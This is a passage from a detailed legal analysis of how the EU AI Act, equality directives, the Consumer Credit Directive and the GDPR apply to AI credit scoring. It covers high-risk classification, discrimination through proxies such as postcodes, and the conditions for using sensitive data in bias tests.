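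Tools used alongside the score can still qualify for the exemption. For example, a program that turns scanned payslips into a table, or flags forms with missing pages, does not evaluate anyone. Its provider must document why it is exempt and register it in an EU database, and an authority can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The exemption does not apply if the tool is part of a larger system whose combined output influences the credit decision, so it is safest to keep the payslip reader as a separate product.

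### Credit scoring and social scoring

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but bans social scoring under Article 5(1)(c), which has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The 2021 proposal would have applied only to public authorities and those acting for them, but the final ban also covers private firms, including lenders.

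An ordinary credit score evaluates people over time and leads to unfavourable treatment, but it remains lawful because the data are related to the decision. Missed loan payments come from the same context as a new loan, and refusing credit to someone who has recently defaulted is proportionate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices therefore place scoring based on income, expenses and other financial circumstances outside the ban on social scoring, provided that the data are relevant and the lender complies with consumer protection law.

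A lender would run a much higher risk of breaching this ban if it marked applicants down for quarrels with neighbours or for their social media contacts. Data on shopping habits falls somewhere in between, because it is financial information of a sort but also reveals a lot about a person's private life. Other laws limit which inputs a lender can use even where this ban does not apply.

### Four cases

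The table applies the tests to four common systems, assuming that each one is an AI system and deals with individuals.

| System | High-risk? | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's own mortgage model | Yes | The bank | The bank |
| A score bought from a scoring company | Yes | The scoring company | The bank, if it runs the system itself; otherwise probably the scoring company |
| A buy-now-pay-later check | Probably | The payment firm, if it built the check | The payment firm |
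| A fraud filter from a software company | No, if fraud detection is its main purpose | The software company | The bank |

The mortgage model is the simplest. It remains high-risk if the bank also uses it to calculate capital.

When a bank buys credit scoring from another company, whether the bank is the deployer can depend on who runs the system. If the bank installs the company's software and runs it on its own applicants, it uses the system under its own authority and is the deployer. Often the company runs the system on its own computers and sends the bank only a number. The European Commission lists this arrangement as an example of a high-risk system, but describes the credit agency as the deployer and the lender as a "third party". On that reading, the bank that refuses the loan might have none of a deployer's duties for the score, which include the fundamental rights impact assessment.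 It could still have those duties for a system of its own that combines the score with other information.

Under Article 25, a bank can also become a provider without building a system itself. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, a bank takes on the provider's duties if it buys a tool for sorting customers into marketing groups and then starts refusing loans to one of the groups. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must generally supply documents, information about known limitations and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

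Buy-now-pay-later firms let shoppers pay some weeks after a purchase, and check in seconds whether a shopper is likely to pay. The draft has no example of such a check, but the check fits the wording of point 5(b) because it evaluates a person's ability and willingness to pay, and the Commission counts offering credit as essential. The EU's new consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also brings most of these offers under consumer credit law. A firm that financed only holidays might argue that its credit was non-essential. The shop is normally neither provider nor deployer, since it only passes the customer to the payment firm.

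The fraud filter is the system most likely to end up assessing creditworthiness too. Lenders often suspect fraud when a borrower never makes even the first payment, and some train their filters to predict this. But people also miss a first payment because they have run out of money, so a filter trained this way partly predicts ability to repay. Labelling it a fraud tool would then be a weak argument against classifying it as high-risk.

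### The start date and the models already in use

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start of the high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, while the others were still in development.

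The delay also widens the exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2). A high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the duties start is exempt from the Act, apart from its prohibitions, until its design changes significantly. The cut-off moved with the start date, though the May draft still gives the old date in places. A credit-scoring system that a bank launches in November 2027 will therefore be exempt from duties that would have applied to it under the original timetable.

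The exemption applies by "type and model", so a scoring company that supplies its system to one bank before the cut-off can go on supplying the same system to other banks afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no final date for systems used by private lenders.

How long an old score stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates this with a "substantial modification", which Recital 128 describes as either a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of intended purpose. Replacing the regression with several hundred decision trees would surely qualify, but moving the score to a new server probably would not.

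Refitting is the difficult case, and lenders do it routinely as the economy changes. Suppose a bank refits the small formula on recent loans, and only the constant changes, from −2.0 to −1.6. The applicant with five years in the job and no missed payments now has a $z$ of −2.1 and an estimated probability of default of about 11%, up from about 8%. With the cut-off at 10%, the bank now refuses a loan it would have granted before. The change may well affect compliance, because the data are new and a provider's duties include examining the data for bias. However, the bank can say that its design has not changed, since the inputs and the form of the model are the same.

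For models that banks also use to calculate capital, the European Commission suggests looking to the rules on "material changes". This is practical because banks and their supervisors already apply those rules, but they exist to protect the bank's solvency. Refitting a model could double refusals in one district while barely changing total expected losses.

The exemption gives lenders a reason to launch a scoring model early and then leave it unchanged. Few models are likely to stay unchanged for decades, because they gradually lose accuracy, which costs the lender money. Until they are changed, though, the models exempt from the Act's bias checks will include the oldest ones, whose training data reflect the lending decisions of earlier years. Equality law and the GDPR still apply to these models, but an applicant who suspects discrimination will not have the documentation and testing that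 the AI Act requires for newer systems.

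## Deciding which characteristics a credit score may use

The AI Act does not list forbidden inputs for credit scores, nor does it define or ban discrimination in lending. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". Those prohibitions are in other instruments, one of which has applied to lenders only since 20 November 2026.

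### Grounds and laws

The table shows whether each instrument protects a ground when someone applies for a consumer loan.

| Ground | Race Equality Directive (2000/43) | Sex equality in goods and services (2004/113) | Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) | Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
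| Sex | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | No | Only at work | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | No | No | Only at work | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | No | No | Only at work | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | No | No | Only at work | Yes | Yes |
| Language, social origin, property | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality | No | No | No | Yes, within the scope of the EU treaties | Yes |
| Place of residence | No | No | No | Not by name | Yes |

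The Employment Equality Directive has the longest list of grounds among the older directives, but Legal-Island's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (Judgment) [2015]* points out that, unlike the Race Equality Directive, it does not cover goods and services. So these directives prohibit a bank from turning down a job applicant for being Muslim or 60 years old, but not from refusing the same person a loan for the same reason.

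In July 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to close this gap. It would have banned discrimination based on age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation in access to goods and services, among other fields. Such legislation needs the agreement of every government in the Council, and they never all agreed. The Commission put the proposal on its list of planned withdrawals in February 2025. No such directive is in force, so protection against these forms of discrimination in access to goods and services depends on national law.

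Article 21 of the Charter has a long, open list of grounds, but the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, not to private banks. The Court of Justice has nonetheless applied Article 21 between private parties in fields that EU legislation already covers, as in *Egenberger* (2018), where a church organisation had passed over a job applicant. Haipola, in a Finnish thesis on automated decisions, writes that Article 21 has this effect only to some extent. A rejected borrower could now argue that consumer credit is also such a field, but the argument would be new, and a lender can't know whether a court would accept it.

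### What the Consumer Credit Directive changes

The last column of the table adds the Consumer Credit Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers loans to consumers of up to €100,000. Under Article 6, the conditions for getting credit must not discriminate against people legally resident in the Union because of their nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the Charter.

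This protects people in consumer lending from discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, which the equality directives never did. The score that unfairly marks down applicants over 65, for example, can now be challenged under EU law too. The change also broadens what a provider looks for under the AI Act when it examines its data for "discrimination prohibited under Union law", because that phrase now covers more grounds than it did when the legislators wrote it.

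Mortgages are outside the directive, because a separate directive regulates them. For a mortgage model like De Volksbank's, the old gaps therefore remain.

Article 6 also contains an exception that lets lenders offer different conditions of access to credit where "objective criteria" duly justify them. Some exception was unavoidable because the Charter's list includes property, and a lender that counts an applicant's savings treats people differently by property. But the exception is not limited to property, so a lender could argue that default rates by age are also an objective criterion. On a narrower reading, the criterion must concern the applicant's own circumstances, such as an income that will fall at retirement before the loan is repaid. This reading looks safer, partly because of what the directive requires lenders to assess. The exception should make little difference for ethnic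 origin and sex, because the older directives also apply and do not let a lender justify direct discrimination on the ground that it improves forecasts.

"Place of residence" is a second uncertain phrase. It may have been meant mainly for people who live in one member state and want to borrow in another. But the wording isn't limited to countries, and a score that deducts points for certain postcodes treats applicants differently because of where they live. A lender that uses postcodes should at least be ready to state its objective criteria.

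The legislators added in recital 31 that lenders do not have to provide services in areas where they do no business. An online lender might declare a mostly Roma district outside its business area, which would have the same effect as a very large deduction from its residents' credit scores. The Race Equality Directive would still apply if the lender excluded the district because its residents are mostly Roma.

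The directive's effect in a state depends largely on whether that state has written it into its own law. Article 48 required states to do so by 20 November 2025 and to apply the new rules a year later. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 states that had not reported full transposition, listed in CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. By 1 October, 16 states still had not done so, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, and the Commission gave them two months before it might take them to court, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Austria was on the January list but not the October one. Its Consumer Credit Act 2026 implements the directive, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by the trade association Handelsverband.

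A state on the October list may already have some of the rules in place. Where it lacks a rule, an applicant generally can't invoke the directive itself against a private bank. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the applicant may be able to claim damages from the state. A lender active in several countries would be practical to design its score to comply with Article 6 everywhere, since the late states will have to adopt it anyway.

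### Inputs that the directive keeps out

The directive also limits the information lenders may use to assess creditworthiness. Under Article 18(3), they must rely on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. It may not include special categories of personal data or come from social networks. Under Article 19(5), lenders must not process either kind of data if they find it in a credit database.

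The GDPR lets people consent to the use of their sensitive data for many purposes, but Article 18(3) contains no exception for consent. Evidence of good health therefore can't count in an applicant's favour, even if they volunteer it. This ban applies to assessing applicants, while Article 4a of the AI Act governs whether a provider may hold sensitive data to test its score for bias.

Bank statements are the best evidence of income and expenses, but they make the bar on using special categories of data hard to respect because they also show donations to a mosque, trade-union dues and payments to a fertility clinic. In a Lithuanian case of 2022 (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that data count as a special category if they reveal sensitive information indirectly. In that case, a spouse's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. A lender that feeds raw transactions into a neural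 network is therefore probably using special categories of data, whatever the network does with them. The lender can reduce the risk by giving the model only a few totals from the statement, such as rent, loan repayments and other regular spending.

Sex and age are not special categories, so this ban does not cover them. They are hardly "financial and economic circumstances" either. A bank needs a customer's date of birth to identify them and check that they are an adult, but that does not mean the credit score may use it.

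In practice, the directive also requires lenders to use some inputs. Article 18(11) forbids an assessment based only on credit history, and under recital 55 the minimum is income and expenses. The formula for $z$ shown earlier uses only missed payments and years in the current job, so it could not be a bank's whole assessment of a consumer. These requirements and the case law on statistics both push lenders towards using facts about the individual.

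### Judging a person by a group's figures

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. He was a Finnish speaker from a sparsely populated part of Finland, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. He asked the company for its reasons, and the country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman later took up the case. The company had used a statistical score built on gender, age, language and place of residence, and had not looked at his own finances.

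Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided the case on 21 March 2018. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct discrimination on multiple grounds. The tribunal forbade the company to continue and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that, in separate proceedings, the Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed personal data when assessing creditworthiness.

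The company may well have been right that men in that age group defaulted more often than women, but that did not excuse it from assessing the man who had applied. The tribunal applied Finnish law, which protected more grounds in lending than the EU directives did at the time, so its decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but its central point is still relevant there.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had considered the same question in insurance. Directive 2004/113 generally forbade insurers to charge men and women different premiums, but Article 5(2) let member states keep such differences where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law that used this option. In *Case C‑236/09* (2011), the Court declared Article 5(2) invalid, with effect from 21 December 2012.

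In *Test-Achats*, the Court reasoned that the directive's purpose was equal treatment in premiums, and that an exception with no end date could defeat that purpose indefinitely. Commentators sometimes cite the case for the broader proposition that group statistics can never justify treating people differently by sex. That argument comes from Kokott (2010), *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, the independent advice that the Court received before it ruled. Kokott reasoned that people's working lives, diet, smoking and other habits affect how long they live, and that insurers use sex as a stand-in because it is easy to observe. Kokott also thought that nobody would accept premiums that varied with skin colour, even if the statistics supported them.

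A serious objection to this is that every credit score is based on a group's figures. The applicant with one missed payment had a 17% estimated probability of default because roughly that share of similar past borrowers defaulted. Some people with a missed payment would have repaid in full, but they are scored as members of a risky group, just as the man from rural Finland was by Svea Ekonomi. Leaving out a predictive characteristic also makes a score less accurate. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply with otherwise identical files, and 6% of the women and 8% of the men default. A score that leaves out sex gives everyone a 7% probability of default, which overstates the women's risk.

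EU law accepts that drawback for the characteristics it protects. It does not forbid statistical inference in general, and a missed payment is at least something the applicant did. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. For example, engine size may affect the price of car insurance even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. A driver's shoe size would presumably not be allowed, because it predicts accidents only by indicating the driver's sex. The same distinction is useful for lenders. Monthly debt repayments may differ between the sexes, but they affect anyone's ability to take on another loan.

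### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

The main authority on proxies for ethnic origin is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). The electricity supplier CHEZ had fixed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but at about 1.7 metres in other districts. CHEZ said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. As a result, even residents who had done neither could no longer read their own consumption.

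The complainant, Anelia Nikolova, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma herself. The Court held that the Race Equality Directive still protected her, because a measure connected with her Roma neighbours' origin put her at the same disadvantage as them. By the same reasoning, anyone who loses points on a credit score for living in a Roma district may have a claim, whatever their own origin.

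The practice could be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on why CHEZ adopted it. Cox (2015), a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, explains that it was direct if CHEZ had acted because of the ethnicity of most residents, for instance by choosing districts for their Roma population. The Court left that finding to the Bulgarian judges but told them to consider that CHEZ had used the high meters only in Roma districts, had suggested that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and had offered no proof of it because it considered the problem common knowledge. If CHEZ's reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and CHEZ would have to justify it.

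CHEZ also wanted to limit the comparison to districts with similar levels of tampering, but the Court compared the district with all the other urban districts that CHEZ supplied. A bank should therefore expect a court to compare a penalised postcode with the rest of the bank's lending area. The bank can cite the postcode's default rate to justify the deduction, but not to argue that there was no difference in treatment.

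The same postcode deduction in a scorecard can be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on why a manager added it. If the manager added the postcode because "that is where the Roma live", the discrimination is direct. It is probably indirect if the manager added all postcodes because local unemployment affects repayment, and nobody considered who lives where. Using a proxy that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex, is direct discrimination whatever the manager's reason.

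The Court has been less willing to treat other proxies as ethnic discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), a Danish finance company demanded a passport or residence permit from a car buyer because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. His partner, born in Denmark, did not have to produce one. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth is only one of many factors that make up a person's ethnic origin and the rule burdened everyone born outside the EU and its close partners, whatever their ethnic group. Most people in Nikolova's district belonged to one identifiable group, and it is hard to see any other reason why a neighbourhood can serve as a proxy for ethnic origin when a country of birth can't.

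### A postcode under the justification test

If the bank included the postcode without intending to discriminate, but the effect is indirect discrimination, it has to show that it is pursuing a legitimate aim and that the postcode is suitable and necessary for achieving it. In an invented example, the bank has 10,000 applicants during a trial year, 500 of them from a mostly Roma district. It lends to everyone whom either version of its score would accept, so that it can compare the two versions.

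| | Score without postcode | Score with postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Borrowers who default | 400 | 392 |
| Refusals in the district | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Refusals elsewhere | 1,900 of 9,500 (20%) | 1,800 of 9,500 (about 19%) |

Using the postcode shifts 100 loans from applicants in the district to applicants elsewhere. Twelve of the 100 people who lose out would have defaulted, while four of the 100 who gain do default, which accounts for the eight avoided defaults. At an average loss of €3,000 per default, this saves the bank €24,000, or €3 for each loan it grants.

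The aim is not in doubt, since the Consumer Credit Directive itself requires lenders to check that borrowers are likely to repay.

The bank needs evidence that using the district is suitable. Twelve defaults against four is a noticeable gap, but with only 100 people in each group, some of it could be chance. The bank should check whether the improvement in prediction holds in another year's applications. A court is unlikely to accept the claim that everyone knows the district is risky, since CHEZ made much the same argument about tampering and the Court of Justice found it insufficient.

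To show that using the postcode is necessary, the bank has to consider less harmful ways of reaching the same aim. It could verify each applicant's rent and regular spending, which it should be doing anyway under Article 18(3). If a score with this information and no postcode produced 394 defaults and refused 22% of applicants in the district, adding the postcode would prevent only two defaults, or €6,000 in losses, and the bank's case for needing it would be very weak. Competitors' practices are also relevant. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian equality commission pointed out that other suppliers had stopped using the high meters and fought tampering by other methods.

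A measure can be disproportionate even if no alternative works as well, because the Court also weighs the disadvantage it causes against its aim. In its press summary of *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) said that placing the meters high seemed disproportionate even if the tampering was real. The high meters were offensive and stigmatising to a whole district. By using the postcode, the bank avoids eight defaults but refuses loans to 88 people who would have repaid them, and it doubles the refusal rate in a district whose residents did nothing to deserve it.

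The bank could reply that refusal spares the 12 applicants who would have defaulted a debt they could not repay, and that preventing over-indebtedness is one purpose of the directive. A court would also have to take the postcode more seriously if using it cut defaults from 400 to 300. The postcode might reflect something real, such as the closure of the district's largest employer, but the bank can then ask applicants where they work. On the figures above, I expect the postcode to fail. A lender that wants to keep a variable like it should write down how it compares with the alternatives before anyone complains.

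### Whether learned proxies fit these categories

When a manager adds postcodes to a credit score, a court can look for the manager's reason. But an opaque model can combine many inputs into proxies that nobody chose, and lawyers disagree about how to classify the result.

Discrimination in credit scoring is more commonly classified as indirect, because each input looks neutral, nobody chose it for its link to a protected group, and the harm appears as a difference in results between groups. This classification is convenient for lenders because it allows them to justify the difference. It also suits cases involving opaque models, since a claimant must compare outcomes but doesn't have to explain how the model reached them.

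Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth have argued that lawyers give that answer too quickly. Direct discrimination does not require intention, so it can occur even when no manager is prejudiced. If a combination of inputs amounts to the protected characteristic, the model is treating people according to that characteristic. *Jyske Finans* may even support this argument. If ethnic origin consists of many factors and no single one is enough, a model that combines dozens of them comes closer to ethnic origin than the driving licence in that case did.

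It is hard to say how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic. The Court's standard example is pregnancy, which has no exceptions in one direction, because all the pregnant people the Court had in mind were women. Proxies that a model learns have many exceptions. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 applicants are Roma, and that a pattern inside the model flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It then flags 450 Roma applicants and 475 others, so most of the people it penalises are not Roma. After *CHEZ*, the 475 might have a claim as well, but a court could equally conclude that a pattern with so many exceptions is not "inseparably linked" to Roma origin.

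*CHEZ* did not make the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination much clearer. In *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, McCrudden asks whether the Court had reconceptualised both, which shows how unsettled the two concepts were even for a practice visible from the street.

Other harms may fit neither category. A model can give lower scores to people who fill in forms at night or own a certain phone, and Sandra Wachter has pointed out that such groups usually have no protection because they do not match any listed ground. Combinations of listed grounds may also go unprotected. In *Parris* (2016), the Court refused to find discrimination in the combined effect of age and sexual orientation when neither ground alone was enough. A score that treats women and Roma each fairly on average could therefore penalise Roma women without clearly breaching the directives. The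 Finnish tribunal considered several grounds together, but it was applying national law.

Indirect discrimination seems to me the better description of most learned proxies, because it does not require a reason related to the protected characteristic, and no person supplied one when the model was fitted. That could change if a provider discovers that a pattern in its model works mainly by picking out Roma applicants, and keeps the pattern for that predictive value. The Court in *CHEZ* asked why the company had maintained the measure as well as why it had introduced it, so a judge may well find such a reason in the provider's decision to keep the pattern.

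## Obtaining sensitive data to test for bias

A bank needs data on applicants' ethnic origin to test its credit score for ethnic bias and to look for proxies for ethnic origin, but the GDPR generally forbids it to process such data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) describes a way to find proxies. The developer checks how closely each input is related to people's ethnic origin, then tries to predict their origin from all the inputs together. This also works on the inputs of an opaque model, but only if the developer has people's true origins to check the predictions against.

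### Whether the GDPR already allowed such tests

Before the AI Act, some equality lawyers suggested that data protection law did not prevent organisations from using sensitive data to fight discrimination. Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius disagreed in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*. They identified five exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR that might cover a bias test, but argued that the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data still applies in most circumstances.

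Explicit consent is the most promising of these exceptions. But consent is valid only if people give it freely, and someone who needs a loan may worry that the bank will hold a refusal against them. The exception for legal claims suits a bank that is defending a lawsuit better than one making a routine check for bias. The exceptions for social security, substantial public interest and research depend on a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of sensitive data to test for bias.

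The GDPR's aims supported the equality lawyers' view, since its preamble asks organisations to prevent discriminatory effects. But a bank could hardly rely on a preamble to justify collecting ethnic data when the fine for a mistake can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council have since accepted the stricter view, at least by implication. Recital 9 of their Digital Omnibus on AI describes the AI Act as providing a legal basis for using sensitive data in bias tests, which testers would not need if the GDPR already allowed such use.

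### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The permission has been through four versions.

| Version | Who may use sensitive data | For which systems | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal, Article 10(5) | Providers | High-risk | Strictly necessary |
| AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) | Providers | High-risk | Strictly necessary |
| Commission's proposed amendment, November 2025 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems and models | Necessary |
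| Article 4a, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems and models | Strictly necessary |

The 2021 proposal covered "bias monitoring, detection and correction" and named a few safeguards, such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). In the adopted text, the legislators dropped the word "monitoring" and expanded the safeguards into six conditions. Van Bekkum thinks they deleted the word deliberately to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

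The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which keeps the six conditions almost word for word. The Commission had wanted to lower the standard from strict necessity to necessity, but the Council and the Parliament both restored strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Paragraph 1 of Article 4a applies to providers of high-risk systems and refers to their duty to examine data for bias. Paragraph 2, which is new, extends the permission to use sensitive data to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the bias they are looking for is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A bank that buys its credit score can therefore test it on its own applicants. It can also test its fraud filter and its separate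 model for setting interest rates, which the high-risk rules do not cover.

But paragraph 2 also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias or correct it. A bank therefore does not breach Article 4a if it chooses not to test a bought-in credit score for bias. However, not testing is no defence under equality law, because discrimination does not require intent.

Paragraph 2 may also allow broader tests. Van Bekkum argued that the old exception covered only bias in the data sets used for training, validation and testing, because the provider's duty concerns those data sets. A provider could not use it to look for bias caused by the algorithm's design or by how a customer used the algorithm. Paragraph 1 still refers to the same duty, so this limit may remain for providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 does not mention data sets, so a bank can plausibly use it to compare actual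 refusals.

### The start date and the ordinary legal basis

Article 4a already applies, although the high-risk duties for credit scoring don't start until December 2027. It belongs to Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, so Article 4a could have applied as soon as the Omnibus introduced it on 27 July 2026. In recital 9, the legislators say the permission should apply from the Act's "date of entry into application", so that providers can prepare for their duties. That phrase could also mean the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. Both dates have passed. The old Article 10(5) was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, so it was removed before anyone could use it.

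Article 111(2) exempts existing models from "this Regulation" until their design changes significantly. Taken literally, this would also deny their operators the permission in Article 4a. Every credit score now in use predates the high-risk duties, so on that reading hardly any lender could use the permission yet, which can't be what the legislators intended in recital 9.

Article 4a removes the obstacle in Article 9 of the GDPR, but the bank also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary grounds for processing, listed in Article 6. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground for providers, because they have to examine their data for bias. That ground is weak before the duty starts to apply, and it doesn't fit deployers under Article 4a(2), because they have no such duty. A bank testing a score it buys from a provider will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests. It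 must then inform applicants and let them object, and if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

### The six conditions in practice

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the score it buys disadvantages Roma. It surveys last year's 10,000 applicants for personal loans, 500 of whom are Roma. Suppose also, for now, that everyone answers truthfully.

The bank first has to show that the processing is strictly necessary. Van Bekkum concludes from the Court of Justice's data protection cases, which apply this test, that the tester must define the purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. "Checking fairness" is too vague, but "comparing refusal rates for Roma and other applicants for personal loans in 2026" is probably precise enough. That comparison needs only each applicant's origin and the bank's decision. A search for proxies also needs the score's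 inputs, so the bank should justify that search separately.

Using fewer people is less intrusive, but too small a sample makes the test useless. Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 applicants are Roma, and the bank refuses 30% of them and 20% of the others. A test on all 10,000 measures this gap of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 Roma, and the margin would be about 13 points, so the bank could not tell the gap from chance. The bank would do better to keep the answers of all 500 Roma and a random 500 of the others. The margin is then about 5 points, and the bank can delete the remaining 9,000 answers straight away.

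The table applies the six conditions to this test.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What would satisfy it | What would breach it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The bank asked the national statistics office for anonymous totals, which it could not provide for Roma | The bank never considered an alternative | A dated comparison of the alternatives, with the office's reply |
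| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Codes replace names, and the bank's lending and marketing systems cannot reach the file | Marketing staff use the survey to choose whom to send offers | A description of the system and the results of security tests |
| (c) Strict, documented controls on access, with duties of confidentiality | Two named analysts can open the file | A whole department shares one password | The access log and signed confidentiality agreements |
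| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | The bank sends the scoring company a table of refusal rates | The bank sends it the survey answers | A log of everything that left the secure system |
| (e) Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The bank deletes the file and its backups after a successful retest | The bank keeps the file in case it is useful later | A deletion log that includes the backups |
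| (f) Reasons in the records that the GDPR requires | An entry names the suspected bias and explains why other data would not do | The entry reads "fairness testing" | The entry itself, dated before the test |

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a similar checklist for hiring systems. The checklist, written for the old Article 10(5), covers access logs, retention periods, proof of deletion and written justification. Its questions apply equally well to credit scoring.

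Reusing the data for another purpose is probably the easiest breach to commit. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* gives the example of an employer that collects sensitive data to correct a bias in recruitment and then uses them for something else, which would violate both the AI Act and the GDPR. A lender that let the survey answers influence loan decisions would also break the Consumer Credit Directive's ban on using special categories of data to assess applicants.

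Replacing names with codes offers limited protection. The file for a proxy search might contain someone's postcode, age, employer and loan amount, and a colleague who knows those details could easily work out whose record it is. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, makes this objection to pseudonymisation and adds that advanced AI tools have made it easier to re-identify people. The bank could reduce the risk by replacing exact ages and amounts with bands, though this may hide some proxies.

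### Outside auditors and repeated tests

The AI Act does not define "other parties" in condition (d). An independent audit firm is another party in the ordinary sense, so on a strict reading the bank can't show it the file. The bank could argue that the GDPR distinguishes a third party from a "processor", a contractor that handles data on a company's behalf and under its instructions, and that condition (c) refers to "authorised persons" rather than employees. This argument is reasonable but untested, and it would be odd for an independent auditor to take instructions from the bank it is auditing.

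It would be safer for the auditor to write the test program and have one of the bank's analysts run it. The auditor would receive only totals, and could check the numbers of applicants and refusals against the bank's ordinary records. The bank could still cheat by altering the answers about ethnic origin. Totals for small groups can also reveal a person's ethnic origin, for example if a table shows that a branch refused its only Roma applicant.

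Condition (d) also prevents the bank from sharing individual survey answers with the scoring company. Under the old rule, only the company could have used the exception, although the bank dealt with the applicants. Van Bekkum thought this made the exception less useful for AI that firms rent as a service, because one provider may serve customers in several countries and know little about how each of them uses the system. The bank can now run the test and send the company the totals, but if the company needs individual records to correct the model, it will have to find its own.

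The deletion rule in condition (e) is workable for a single test. If the bank finds a gap in January and the company supplies a corrected score in June, the bank can keep the file until it has scored the same applicants again and checked that the gap has closed. If the January test finds no gap, there is no bias to correct, so the deadline for deleting the file depends only on the retention period. The bank should then delete the file promptly, because under the GDPR it cannot keep personal data after their purpose has ended. It can keep the totals as long as they identify nobody.

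A test the following year needs new data. Van Bekkum concluded that providers essentially could not use the old exception to monitor a system in use. Article 4a repeats the words "detection and correction", which supports the same reading, but that reading is harder to defend for deployers. The legislators included deployers because their own actions can cause bias, and those actions become visible only when they use the system. It therefore looks lawful for a deployer to run a yearly test if each test has its own written reasons, small sample and deletion date. A permanent field for ethnic origin in every customer's file looks unlawful.

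As a result, the bank loses evidence. If researchers discover a new kind of bias in 2028, the bank can't use the 2026 answers to look for it.

### Asking applicants, or guessing

Article 4a lets a bank process data on ethnic origin, but it does not require anyone to supply them, and banks rarely have them.

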